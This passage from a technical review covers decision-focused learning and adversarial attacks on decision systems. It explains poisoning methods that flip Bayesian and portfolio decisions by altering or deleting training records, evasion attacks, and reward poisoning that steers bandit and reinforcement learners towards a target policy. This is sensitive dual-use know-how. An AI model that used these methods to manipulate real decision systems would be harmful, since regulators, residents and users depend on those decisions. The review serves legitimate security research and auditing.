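Suppose the coast road always takes 12 minutes. The motorway takes 10 in dry weather, 11 in light rain and 30 in heavy rain, when part of it floods. A simple model uses a straight line to predict the motorway's time from the amount of rain, coded as 0 (dry), 1 (light) or 2 (heavy). The table compares the line that has the smallest squared error with another line.

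| Weather | True time | Most accurate line | Other line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Light rain | 11 | 17 | 11 |
| Heavy rain | 30 | 27 | 14 |
| Average squared error | | 18 | 86.7 |

Drivers who follow the most accurate line take the coast road in light rain, which adds a minute to their trip. The other line has almost five times the squared error but leads to the right choice in all three kinds of weather. It badly underestimates the time in heavy rain, but its prediction of 14 minutes is still high enough that drivers take the coast road.

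Decision-focused learning trains the model to minimize decision loss, which favors lines like this. It has no advantage here over a more flexible model that predicts 10, 11 and 30. Elmachtoub and Grigas likewise found in experiments that the benefit generally increased as the model matched the true relationship less closely. When the true relationship was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained with their method even beat a random forest, which is much more flexible.

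Decision loss is hard to minimize. If the model predicts 11.1 minutes for the motorway and 10.9 for the coast road, changing 11.1 to 11.0 does not change the driver's choice. The gradient is therefore zero and provides no direction for adjusting the model. The loss jumps where the two predictions are equal.

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace decision loss with SPO+, a smoother quantity that is never smaller than decision loss. They prove that minimizing SPO+ also minimizes decision loss when the distribution of costs is fully known, continuous and symmetric about its mean. In *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, Liu and Grigas (2021) later bounded the decision loss that can remain when SPO+ is close to its minimum. Researchers still use SPO+, for instance in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026).

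In some problems the best decision changes smoothly with the predictions, so a learner can calculate the gradient directly. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, trained a model to predict electricity demand for scheduling power generation. At each training step, their method chooses a schedule based on the prediction, calculates its cost under the real demand, and adjusts the model to reduce that cost. They differentiate the scheduling problem's optimality conditions to find how the schedule depends on the prediction. Poisoners use the same technique to find how a trained model depends on a planted example. Their model did 38.6% better on the scheduling task than a network trained for accuracy, but in a simulated stock-ordering problem the method's advantage disappeared when the ordinary statistical model had exactly the right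 form.

Kinsey's *An Exploration of Decision Making Models in the Face of Untrusted Data* describes similar results from other researchers. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe tested decision-focused learning on three problems: allocating a budget, matching pairs and making varied recommendations. It predicted less accurately than two-stage learners but made better decisions overall. In another study, researchers used models to choose which tuberculosis patients should get help keeping to their treatment. The decision-focused model was again less accurate, but the help it recommended did 15% more good in total.

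The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Mandi and colleagues explain that the learner has to solve the decision problem for every training example on each pass through the data. This can be impractical for large scheduling or routing problems.

### How the two gradients are related

*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) shows that training for accuracy and training for decisions are closely related. Under certain conditions, the gradient of decision loss is the gradient of squared error with the parts that don't affect the decision removed.

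Suppose a traffic controller splits cars between the two roads, and each road becomes slower as it fills up. The shares $x_1$ and $x_2$ must add up to 1, and the total cost is

$$c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + 2(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$$

With true costs of 10 and 12, the controller should send 75% of the cars along the motorway. If the predictions are wrong by $e_1$ and $e_2$, the decision loss is $(e_1-e_2)^2/16$, as long as both roads still get some traffic. Overestimating both times by 30 minutes does no harm, because only the difference between the errors matters. The gradient of decision loss is

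$$\frac{1}{4}\,(e_1-\bar{e},\; e_2-\bar{e})$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average of the two errors. The gradient of squared error is proportional to $(e_1, e_2)$, so the difference, apart from scale, is that the average error is gone.

In general, the formula is

$$\nabla_{\hat{c}}\,\ell = \left(I - H^{-1}J^{\top}(JH^{-1}J^{\top})^{-1}J\right)H^{-1}(\hat{c}-c)$$

The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the cost curves as the decision changes. $J$ lists the constraints that are binding at the chosen decision, such as the rule that the shares must add up to 1. $H^{-1}$ gives more weight to errors in directions where the cost curves less, because the decision moves further in those directions. The expression in large brackets is a projection, which removes any part of the error that could change the decision only by breaking a binding constraint.

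From this, an attacker can work out how much they lose by aiming at squared error when they want to increase decision loss. If few constraints are binding and the curvature is similar in every direction, the two attacks push the predictions in almost the same direction. If the projection removes most of the error, most of the error caused by an attack on accuracy does not affect the decision. But the formula holds only while the same constraints stay binding, and it requires a curved cost function, which the problem of the driver choosing between two roads lacks. For such problems, Lee and colleagues add a small artificial curvature. They can also put back some of the error that the projection removed, to keep training from stalling.

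They tested their method by training linear models to find the quickest route across a grid. When the true relationship was mildly curved, the chosen routes took 0.14% longer than the best possible with squared-error training and 0.10% longer with their method. When it was strongly curved, the routes took 15.4% longer with squared-error training and 4.2% longer with their method. Training took less than 10 seconds with squared error, 23 to 39 seconds with their method, and more than 40 seconds with SPO+.

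They also changed the decision problem after training. When they swapped the start and end of the route, the model trained on squared error held up best, possibly because the decision-focused models had learned particular routes rather than the costs of all the roads. It also held up best when they allowed new kinds of trade in an investment problem. But it did worse than the decision-focused models in a knapsack problem with reduced capacity. An organization that expects its decisions to change therefore has some reason to prefer accurate predictions, though prioritizing accuracy will not always be the better choice.

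### How adversarial learning has defined success

Butler and colleagues wrote that the end goal in adversarial learning is prediction accuracy. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues had already assigned utilities to both the learner and the adversary in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). *Adversarial classification* (2018) builds on that work and calls it pioneering.

Dalvi and colleagues describe a game between a classifier $C$ and an adversary $A$, who can change a malicious item $x$ into $A(x)$. The two sides' expected utilities are

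$$U_C = \sum_{(x,y)} P(x,y)\Big[U_C\big(C(A(x)),\, y\big) - \sum_i V_i\Big]$$

$$U_A = \sum_{(x,y)} P(x,y)\Big[U_A\big(C(A(x)),\, y\big) - W\big(x, A(x)\big)\Big]$$

Inside the brackets, $U_C$ and $U_A$ are what the classifier and the adversary gain or lose from a classification when the true label is $y$. $V_i$ is what the classifier loses by measuring feature $i$. This loss is negligible for email but could be substantial in counter-terrorism. $W$ is what the adversary loses by changing the item.

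They worked out each side's best move for a naive Bayes spam filter, which adds up the evidence from each word and blocks a message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer looks for the changes that bring the total below the threshold with the smallest loss to the spammer, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from getting the message through. To account for this, the filter takes each message it receives and adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have disguised as that one.

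One of their experiments used 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units of utility for each spam message that got through and lost 1 for each added word. The filter gained 1 for each correct classification, lost 1 for each missed spam message, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate email it blocked. The table gives results for the highest penalty, with accuracy and average utility calculated from the reported errors.

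| Filter | Missed spam | Blocked legitimate emails | Accuracy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attack | 165 | 1 | 94.3% | 0.54 |
| Ordinary, under attack | 481 | 1 | 83.3% | 0.32 |
| Adversary-aware, under attack | 164 | 0 | 94.3% | 0.89 |

The adversary-aware filter under attack was about as accurate as the ordinary filter without an attack, but its average utility was much higher. Almost all of that difference comes from one blocked legitimate email. If blocking a legitimate email is a thousand times worse than missing spam, utility is the right measure, but a single email is weak evidence of how often a filter will make that mistake. Testers need much more data to estimate utility when it depends on rare, serious errors.

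Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for several rounds, and it never reached a stable state. Legitimate-looking words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next. When the spammer stopped using them, they began to look legitimate again.

The model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter, which Lowd and Meek criticized as unrealistic. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data, so it covers evasion but not poisoning.

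Butler and colleagues' remark is therefore wrong about the field as a whole, though it fits most poisoning experiments.

In Dalvi and colleagues' model, each email has its own utility, and the total utility is the sum. In a security game, the patrol plan depends on the predictions for every target at once, so the harm from an error in one prediction is not fixed. Overestimating the ridge's appeal to poachers may do the park no harm or a great deal, depending on the prediction for the waterhole.

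Research on attacks against decisions of this kind is recent. *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) compared attacks aimed at prediction error with attacks aimed at decision loss, both on already trained models. Kinsey described adversarial research on such systems as "almost non-existent".

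## Poisoning aimed at the decision itself

An attacker who wants to cause a bad decision has to anticipate how the learner will fit its model to the poisoned data and what the decision maker will then do with the model's predictions. In *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making*, Kinsey, Wong and colleagues (2022) add the decision maker's response to the bilevel problem that other poisoners solve.

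### Three nested problems

Suppose an investor has to choose a decision $x$, such as how to divide money between shares. Its utility $f(x, y)$ depends on something unknown, $y$, such as next month's returns. A model $g$ with parameters $w$ predicts $y$ from inputs $z$, such as recent prices. The attacker can change the inputs of every training example by a small amount $\epsilon_i$, within fixed limits. To do the investor as much harm as possible, they solve

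$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\epsilon} \;\; & f(x^*, y) \\
\text{subject to} \;\; & x^* \in \arg\max_{x} \, f\big(x, \, g(z, w^*)\big) \\
& w^* \in \arg\min_{w} \, L\big(\{(z_i + \epsilon_i, \, y_i)\}, \, w\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The bottom line is ordinary training on the poisoned data. In the middle line, the investor picks the decision that looks best according to the trained model. The top line is the attacker's goal. It uses the true $y$ because the investor's utility depends on what really happens. An attacker could replace the top line with another goal, such as steering the investor towards one share.

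To improve the poison gradually, the attacker needs to know how a small change in it affects the investor's utility. The chain rule splits this into four factors:

$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = \frac{df}{dx^*} \cdot \frac{dx^*}{dg} \cdot \frac{dg}{dw^*} \cdot \frac{dw^*}{d\epsilon}$$

The first and third are easy to compute. For the second, Kinsey and colleagues differentiate the decision problem's optimality conditions, which works because they consider only problems with a single smooth peak. For the fourth, they differentiate through the training steps, because the alternative rarely suits neural networks.

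The traffic controller from the previous section is a small example. Without congestion, the motorway takes 10 minutes and the coast road 12, and the best plan sends 75% of cars along the motorway. Suppose the controller knows the coast road's time but estimates the motorway's by averaging ten recorded trips. If an attacker adds 20 minutes to one record, the estimate rises from 10 to 12 minutes. The controller then splits traffic evenly between the two roads, and the average travel time rises by 0.25 minutes.

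If the attacker adds one more minute to that record, the estimate rises by 0.1 minutes. Each extra minute in the estimate lowers the motorway's share by 1/8, so the share falls by 0.0125. At an even split, moving cars off the motorway adds 2 minutes to the average travel time per unit of share, so the average rises by another 0.025 minutes. From this, the attacker knows whether to raise or lower the recorded time and how much the change will affect the average.

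The same example shows two ways the search can stall. An attacker who starts from the true records gets a gradient of zero, because a tiny shift in traffic away from the best split does almost no harm. (Kinsey and colleagues start from random alterations.) The gradient can also be zero if the motorway can take only 60% of the cars, because the controller will then send 60% whenever the estimate is below 11.2 minutes. In that case, the plan doesn't change until the attacker adds more than 12 minutes to the record.

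All this assumes a two-stage learner. A decision-focused learner already differentiates the solution to the decision problem at each training step, so the attacker has to differentiate that derivative for every example at every step, and repeat the whole calculation each time they adjust the poison.

### Shares, papers and invented data

*Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making* (Kinsey, 2024) details the experiments, which covered three problems. The first used invented data, with 250 or 750 training examples and a varying number of constraints on the decision.

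In the second, a model learned from the share prices of 50 large American companies over 500 time steps. It predicted each share's next return and how closely the shares moved together. An optimizer then used these predictions to choose a portfolio that balanced return against risk. The attacker altered the recorded prices, which changed both the model's training inputs and the target values it learned to predict.

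The third problem was bipartite matching, which means pairing the members of two groups. The model used the keywords in scientific papers to predict which papers cite each other, and the optimizer used these predictions to match 50 papers with 50 others.

Kinsey and colleagues attacked both kinds of learner. The table gives each learner's utility on the two realistic problems before any attack (higher is better).

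| Problem | Two-stage learner | Decision-focused learner |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | −0.65 to −0.32 | −0.094 to −0.005 |
| Matching | 2.37 to 2.90 | 2.65 to 4.59 |

Attacks on the two-stage learner worked fairly well. The same poisoned data usually harmed a decision-focused learner too, though inconsistently in the portfolio problem. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which kind of learner they face. On the synthetic data, the number of constraints affected how well the attack worked, but with no simple trend, so it is hard to predict one decision problem's vulnerability from another's.

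Attacking the decision-focused learner directly was unreliable. On the invented data, the search sometimes found effective poison but often got stuck. In the portfolio and matching problems, the direct attack lowered utility more than the attack on the two-stage learner did. Kinsey thinks this is mostly because the decision-focused learner started with higher utility, which could therefore fall further.

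The drop in utility measures what the attacker achieved, but an organization choosing between a decision-focused learner and a two-stage learner should compare their utilities after the attack. In an invented example, an attack lowers the decision-focused learner's utility from −0.05 to −0.40 and the two-stage learner's from −0.50 to −0.60. The decision-focused learner loses more than three times as much utility but still makes better decisions.

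The researchers also tried MetaPoison, a method that had worked well against image classifiers. It averages gradients over several models at different stages of training and simulates only two training steps ahead for each, which saves a lot of computation. They used it against a simplified learner, a network that outputs a decision directly without predicting anything first, and hoped the poison would also harm the other two learners. The poison barely harmed the simplified learner. Its effect on the other two followed no clear pattern on the invented data, and it had no effect on them in the portfolio and matching problems.

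Kinsey concludes that methods from computer vision may not suit attacks on decisions. That may be right, but the successful attacks differed from the failed ones in both method and target, so the failures could instead be due to the simplified learner, which modeled the decision problem poorly.

### Robust learners or weak attacks

These results suggest that a decision-focused learner can be hard to attack without being safe.

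When Kinsey widened the limits on each alteration (the attacker's budget), the attack often became less effective. The best possible attack cannot weaken in this way, because an attacker with wider limits can still use any poison that the narrower limits allowed. The search must therefore have missed poison that was available to it. The transferred attacks also suggest this, because they show that an attacker can use less computation to find poison that harms decision-focused learners.

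So the difficulty is mostly in the optimization. Kinsey attributes it to the amount of computation, which they call prohibitive, and to the second derivatives, which may need more numerical precision than standard software provides. Defenders shouldn't rely on either obstacle, because computation gets cheaper and Kinsey suggests several methods that might avoid the nested problem altogether, such as training a network to generate the poison. Lu and colleagues did something similar to attack image classifiers.

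All three kinds of attack targeted the decision, and none simply maximized prediction error. The experiments therefore show that an attacker can damage decisions by poisoning training data, but not how much more damage an attacker does by targeting the decision than by maximizing prediction error.

### Flipping a Bayesian decision

Much of the difficulty comes from differentiating a decision, which may stay the same as the data change and then switch abruptly. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) avoids this problem in attacks on decision makers who use Bayesian statistics.

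A Bayesian decision maker begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities $\theta$. Data turn the prior into a posterior distribution, and the decision maker takes the action with the highest expected utility under it. Naveiro and colleagues' attacker can only delete records or duplicate them, so every record left in the data is genuine. If $w_i$ is the number of copies of record $X_i$ that remain, the posterior becomes

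$$\pi_w(\theta) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta) \prod_{i} \pi(X_i \mid \theta)^{w_i}$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior and $\pi(X_i \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the record given $\theta$.

Say the attacker wants the decision maker to choose action $d_A$. For every other action $d_k$, define the utility gap

$$g_k(\theta) = u(d_k, \theta) - u(d_A, \theta)$$

The decision maker will choose $d_A$ if the expected value of every gap is below zero. Nothing else about the posterior matters. The attacker picks a safety margin $\gamma$ and minimizes

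$$\sum_{k \neq A} \big( \mathbb{E}_{w}[g_k] + \gamma \big)^2$$

which pulls each expected gap towards $-\gamma$. Once the sum is below $\gamma^2$, every expected gap must be less than $\gamma$ away from $-\gamma$, so every one is negative and the attack has succeeded.

In an invented example, a water company must decide whether to replace a type of pump or keep it. Replacing a pump costs £200, and a failure costs £1,000. If a pump fails with probability $p$, keeping it costs on average $1000p - 200$ pounds more than replacing it. The company has records of 18 pumps, 4 of which failed. With a prior that treats all values of $p$ as equally likely, its estimate of $p$ is $(4+1)/(18+2)$, or 25%, so the expected gap is £50 in favour of replacement.

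The pump's manufacturer wants to avoid a recall. If it deletes one of the failures, the estimate drops to 4/19 and the gap to about £11. If it deletes two, the estimate drops to 3/18 and the gap to −£33, so the company keeps the pumps. The model's accuracy in labelling each pump "will fail" or "won't fail" doesn't change, because the estimated probability is below one half in every case and the label is always "won't fail".

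With more complicated models, the attacker has to find out which records to delete. The rate at which an expected gap changes with the weight of a record turns out to be a covariance:

$$\frac{\partial \, \mathbb{E}_w[g_k]}{\partial w_i} = \operatorname{Cov}_w\big( g_k(\theta), \; \log \pi(X_i \mid \theta) \big)$$

If the values of $\theta$ that make a record more probable also tend to make the gap larger, deleting that record shrinks the gap. A failed pump is such a record, because a high $p$ makes failure more probable and strengthens the case for replacement. The attacker can estimate the covariance from posterior samples, without differentiating through training. Although the decision changes abruptly, the expected gap changes smoothly, so the attacker can follow its gradient long before the decision flips.

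Naveiro and colleagues let the weights take fractional values, follow the gradient and then round the weights. Drawing new samples from the posterior at every step takes the most computation. The method also extends to continuous decisions, such as a dose. The attacker then tries to make the slope of the expected utility zero at the dose they want. If the expected utility has a single peak, that dose maximizes it.

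### Seven homes out of 919

They tested this on a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes in Minnesota. In their scenario, a regulator must decide whether to order work on a new home in Lake County. The work costs 2,000, and the expected health cost depends on how much radon the model predicts. With all the data, the expected health cost is about 2,188, so the regulator orders the work. A developer who wants to avoid the work can delete homes from the survey, but not those in Lake County, where someone might notice the deletions.

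Deleting seven homes, 0.76% of the data, reversed the decision. The expected health cost fell to 1,976, and the gap went from 188 in favour of the work to 24 against it. Deleting six homes brought the gap to almost exactly zero but did not reverse the decision.

Deleting homes in other counties affected the predictions for Lake County because the model shares information between counties. This sharing is normally an advantage, since some counties have few measurements of their own. The deletions lowered the radon level predicted for Lake County. They also reduced the predicted variation between homes, which matters because a few homes with very high readings account for much of the expected cost. Two of the deleted homes had low readings, and removing them raised the expected cost in their own county.

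This is an impressive result, but Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was already close. Close decisions are the easiest to flip, and flipping them does the least harm. With two actions, the difference in expected utility under the clean data is both what the attacker has to overcome and what the decision maker expects to lose if the attack succeeds. Here the regulator's decision loss is 188, under a tenth of the cost of the work. An attacker would presumably need many more deletions to cause a loss ten times as large.

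But the attacker's gain can be much larger than that loss. If the developer would have had to pay for the work, they save 2,000, and the residents bear the health risk. The regulator's loss also adds up if the same model guides decisions about hundreds of homes.

A second experiment used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. The full data linked frequent flooding to higher levels of zinc, with an estimated effect of 0.42 and a 95% credible interval of 0.18 to 0.66 (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability under the model). A regulator might use this result to restrict building on land that floods. After the attacker deleted 20 samples, the estimate fell to 0.05, with an interval of −0.21 to 0.30, which left little evidence of a link.

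The optimized attack's 20 samples included only 8 of the 20 that individually gave the strongest support for the link. When the researchers deleted the 20 individually strongest samples instead, the estimate fell only to about 0.27, and the whole interval stayed above zero. A defender who inspects the most influential records one at a time could therefore miss most of the records that matter as a group.

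Naveiro and colleagues also measured how much further an attacker can move one coefficient when it doesn't try to preserve the rest of the posterior. In a simulated regression with 200 records, one attacker tried only to move a coefficient from about 2 to 0. Another tried to make the same change while keeping the rest of the posterior as it was. With 100 deletions or duplications, the first attacker moved the coefficient to 0 and the second only to about 0.5. As a side effect, the first attack moved another coefficient from about −0.8 to 0.7. The number of changes was unrealistically large, and the two attacks differed little when the regression's input variables were only weakly correlated. Still, the result is direct evidence that poisoning can do more when it targets only the quantity a decision depends on.

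### Using the attack as an audit

The attacker in these experiments knows the data, the model and the decision maker's utilities. Few real attackers know all that, but the decision maker does. Naveiro and colleagues suggest that decision makers run the attack on their own data to find out how few records their decision depends on. A regulator who learned that records from seven homes in other counties could reverse an order might collect more measurements in Lake County before deciding.

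Such an audit can prove only that a decision is fragile. If the search finds seven records that flip the decision, seven are enough, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed, as Kinsey's results show. Levine and Feizi's certificates, by contrast, can prove robustness but not fragility.

A defender can also use the same kind of calculation to repair a model. In *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) study decisions with linear costs, such as choosing a route. They measure how far a prediction is from the boundary where the best route changes, and estimate how each training record moves the prediction towards or away from that boundary.

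For a linear model trained on squared error, a record's influence on a prediction is the product of how far the record's error points across the boundary and how closely its inputs resemble those of the case being predicted. The method uses a small set of clean examples to find predictions on the wrong side of the boundary. It then gives less weight to records that push predictions the wrong way, refits the model and repeats. This reduced decision loss on random problems and shortest-path problems.

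The theory behind the method assumes that the direction of the corruption does not depend on the fitted model or the clean examples. An attacker who knew about the method could design poison to evade it, as Koh and colleagues did with filters, so its success against noise doesn't show that it would stop a deliberate poisoner.

### Seeking error or seeking loss

Testing whether aiming at the decision does more harm requires running both attacks on the same models. Farhat did this, but with evasion attacks on trained models instead of poisoning.

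An attack's success is harder to measure here than with a classifier. As Mandi and colleagues point out, evasion is usually defined for models with a limited set of possible answers, where an attack either changes the answer or does not. But a model that predicts prices will change its output at least a little whenever its inputs change. One solution is to measure the cost of the resulting decisions. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) does this for electricity, where operators use a forecast of demand to decide a day ahead which generators to start. The paper's measure of cost includes running the generators and cutting off customers when the chosen generators can't meet the real demand.

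Farhat measured both prediction error and decision loss. Both of his attacks take a single step:

$$\tilde{z} = z + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big( \nabla_z J \big)$$

Both attacks move every input by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever increases $J$. In the error-seeking attack, $J$ is the prediction error, and in the loss-seeking attack it is the smooth substitute for the decision loss that each method uses in training.

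He compared a two-stage learner with ten kinds of decision-focused learner on three problems. In the knapsack problem, the model predicted electricity prices for the 48 half-hours of a day, and the optimizer picked the most valuable set of half-hours that fitted within a limit. The other two problems were choosing a portfolio and finding the quickest path across a map from the computer game Warcraft.

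The choice of attack mattered most in the knapsack problem. The learners that made the best decisions before poisoning held up best against the error-seeking attack and worst against the loss-seeking one, while the learners that made the worst decisions showed the reverse pattern. The learner trained with SPO+, Elmachtoub and Grigas's method, did well against the error-seeking attack and poorly against the loss-seeking one at both limits Farhat tried. A tester who used only the error-seeking attack would have favoured the learners that the loss-seeking attack damaged most.

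The example of the driver choosing between two roads suggests why. The motorway really takes 10 minutes and the coast road 12. A decision-focused model might predict 5 and 20, which is inaccurate but leads to the right choice. Suppose an attacker can shift each prediction by 8 minutes. An attacker who wants to increase the error lowers the motorway prediction to −3 and raises the coast road prediction to 28, and the driver still takes the motorway. An attacker who wants to increase the loss raises the motorway prediction to 13 and lowers the coast road prediction to 12, and the driver takes the coast road. The two attacks can be the same when the predictions are accurate. If the model predicts 10.5 and 11.5, both attacks raise the first prediction and lower the second.

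Neither attack did much harm in the portfolio problem, and all the learners were fairly robust to both attacks on the Warcraft maps. The learners' predictions in these two problems were also close to the truth, whereas the knapsack learners had large prediction errors even when they made good decisions. Farhat hypothesizes that a model is robust when its predictions are accurate as well as useful, and vulnerable when it reaches good decisions through inaccurate predictions. If so, accuracy has some value even to someone who cares only about utility, because it makes the model less vulnerable to attack.

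Three problems are few to base this on, and they differ in other ways; for example, a knapsack involves yes-or-no choices, while a portfolio can change gradually. The loss-seeking attack also relies on each learner's substitute for decision loss, so a learner may look robust only because its substitute guides the attack poorly. The same ambiguity affects Kinsey's direct attacks. Farhat did not try the loss-seeking attack on the two-stage learner, which has no such substitute, so his results can't show whether training for decisions makes a system easier or harder to attack than training for accuracy.

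## Poisoning the rewards of a learner that acts

Many systems learn from the results of their own decisions. A news site shows a reader an article, records whether the reader clicks on it, and uses the result to choose the next article. The simplest model of such a system is a bandit learner, named after the slot machine. It chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Its regret, or total decision loss, is

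$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option and $\mu_{I_t}$ is that of the option chosen in round $t$.

A good learner tries every option often enough to find the best one, then mostly sticks to it. An ε-greedy learner does this by choosing at random with a small probability that shrinks over time, and otherwise taking the option with the best average so far. A UCB (upper confidence bound) learner takes the option with the highest value of

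$$\hat{\mu}_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the option's average so far, $N_i$ is the number of times the learner has tried it and $\sigma$ measures how noisy the rewards are. The second term is a bonus for options that the learner has rarely tried.

A learner that acts determines which data it gets. If poisoned rewards make a good option look bad, a bandit learner will hardly ever try it again, so it gets little new data that could correct the mistake. A poisoned spam filter, by contrast, still receives all kinds of mail, which may eventually correct it.

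### Making the better options look worse

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each choice and its reward and can change the reward before the learner sees it. The attacker wants the learner to choose one inferior option, the target, almost every time. The attacker doesn't change the target's rewards. When the learner tries another option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to bring that option's average below the target's, with a margin for chance errors. The attacker doesn't need to know the true averages to do this.

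Suppose a learner chooses between two options over 10,000 rounds. It tries the better option 50 times, and the attacker subtracts 0.5 from the reward each time.

| Option | True average | Average the learner sees | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better option | 0.9 | 0.4 | 50 |
| Attacker's target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9,950 |

The attacker changes the rewards by a total of 50 × 0.5 = 25. The learner loses 0.4 × 9,950 = 3,980 in reward, about 159 times as much. Calculated from the rewards the learner recorded, its loss is only 50 × 0.1 = 5, because it chose an option that seemed worse by 0.1 in 50 rounds.

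The learner's estimate for the option it keeps choosing is correct throughout, apart from random error. A tester who checked only the estimate for the option chosen in each round would find an error of 0.5 in 50 rounds and none in the rest, for an average error of 0.0025. A tester who tried both options equally often would find the problem at once. Accuracy is misleading here because the learner's decisions determine which predictions the tester checks.

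The attacker could instead raise the target's rewards, but would then have to pay in every round in which the learner chose it. Adding 0.5 each time would cost 4,975. By lowering the other options' rewards, the attacker pays only when the learner explores, which happens less and less often. For an ε-greedy learner whose exploration probability falls in proportion to $1/t$, Jun and colleagues prove that the total cost grows no faster than

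$$\Big(\sum_i \Delta_i\Big)\log T + \sigma K \sqrt{\log T}$$

ignoring constants and some even slower-growing terms. $K$ is the number of options, and $\Delta_i$ is how much better option $i$ really is than the target (zero if it is worse). The cost of attacking a UCB learner also grows logarithmically. If the number of trials in the example grew with $\log T$, then over 100,000 rounds the learner would try the better option about 62 times. The attacker would spend 31 and the learner would lose almost 40,000.

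In a simulation with two options with average rewards of 0.1 and 0, an ε-greedy learner chose the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 rounds without an attack. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) later reduced the total change to the rewards needed to attack a UCB learner over $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{\log T}$ and proved that no attack could succeed with much less.

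Some bandit algorithms don't assume that rewards have fixed averages, and work even if an adversary chooses the rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that an attacker can mislead these too, with little total change to the rewards. As Jun and colleagues point out, such algorithms treat the rewards they observe as real and are designed to maximize them. In the example, an algorithm that chose the target 9,950 times would have performed well as measured by the altered rewards.

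### Attackers with less access

Few attackers can rewrite every reward. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that recommends restaurants. An attacker can't overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers, but can open fake accounts and rate any restaurant, whether or not the app has just recommended it. The fake ratings have to be within the normal range, such as one to five stars.

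Their attacker waits until the learner has tried each rival option a set number of times, then adds enough fake ratings of the lowest possible value to pull its average below the target's. If an option has 50 real ratings that average 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, 63 ratings of 0 bring the average just below 0.4. The fake ratings also count as trials, so they shrink the bonus that would make a UCB learner return to the option. Zeng and colleagues prove that the learner will probably not return for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of ratings. The attack works only if the target's own average is far enough above the lowest possible rating, so it could not promote a restaurant that averages close to one star.

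An attacker may also change the learner's choice, so that the learner credits one option with another's reward. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, show that this attack can also succeed with a total amount of manipulation that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, $T$. They also propose a defence for a learner that knows an upper limit $A$ on that total. The learner's loss is then at most on the order of $\log T$ or $A$, whichever is larger, so a small amount of manipulation can no longer cause a large loss.

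A contextual bandit learner also receives a description of each option before it chooses, such as a restaurant's features and the user's tastes. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, alter these descriptions rather than the rewards. Their attacker sees the descriptions and the learner's choices, but not the rewards. The attacker infers the learner's preferences from its choices and trains a stand-in model to find small alterations that make a poor option look best. The alterations distort the learner's current choice and also enter its training data, so the attack combines evasion with poisoning.

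On data from the review site Yelp, the attack succeeded 77–79% of the time against two standard UCB learners and 66% of the time against a learner that chooses partly at random. Against two learners designed to resist corrupted data, it succeeded 53–58% of the time.

Telikani and Gandomi also measured the victim's regret. With 200 attacks in 5,000 rounds, one of the resistant learners had an average regret of 673 across three datasets, which they report as 2.8 times the effect of earlier attacks. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as their theory assumes, the attacked rounds can account for at most 200 of that regret. The rest must come from ordinary exploration and the lasting effects of the altered data, and an attack success rate would not measure those effects.

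Their theoretical lower bound on the learner's loss is less convincing. They count an attack as feasible when the permitted alterations are too small to close the gap between two options, but a learner with accurate estimates would still choose correctly in that case.

### Which problems resist cheap attacks

A reinforcement learner's actions affect both its immediate reward and the situations it will face later. A robot that steps left now will have different options a second later. The learner's policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation, or state. An attacker who wants the learner to adopt a particular policy has to make that policy look best over whole sequences of actions.

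Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, work out when an attacker can do this cheaply. They study linear decision problems, in which a list of features describes each combination of state and action, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Write $\pi^\dagger$ for the attacker's target policy, $r$ for the true rewards and $r^\dagger$ for false ones. $Q^\dagger(s,a)$ is the total false reward that the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the target policy afterwards. The test is to find the largest $\epsilon$ for which some false rewards satisfy

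$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^\dagger(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) &\ge Q^\dagger(s, a) + \epsilon \\
r^\dagger(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) &= r(s, \pi^\dagger(s))
\end{aligned}
$$

for every state $s$ that the target policy reaches and every other action $a$. The false rewards must also be a weighted sum of the features, with weights of limited size. The first condition makes the target policy look best by at least $\epsilon$. The second leaves its rewards unchanged, so that the attacker pays nothing once the learner follows it.

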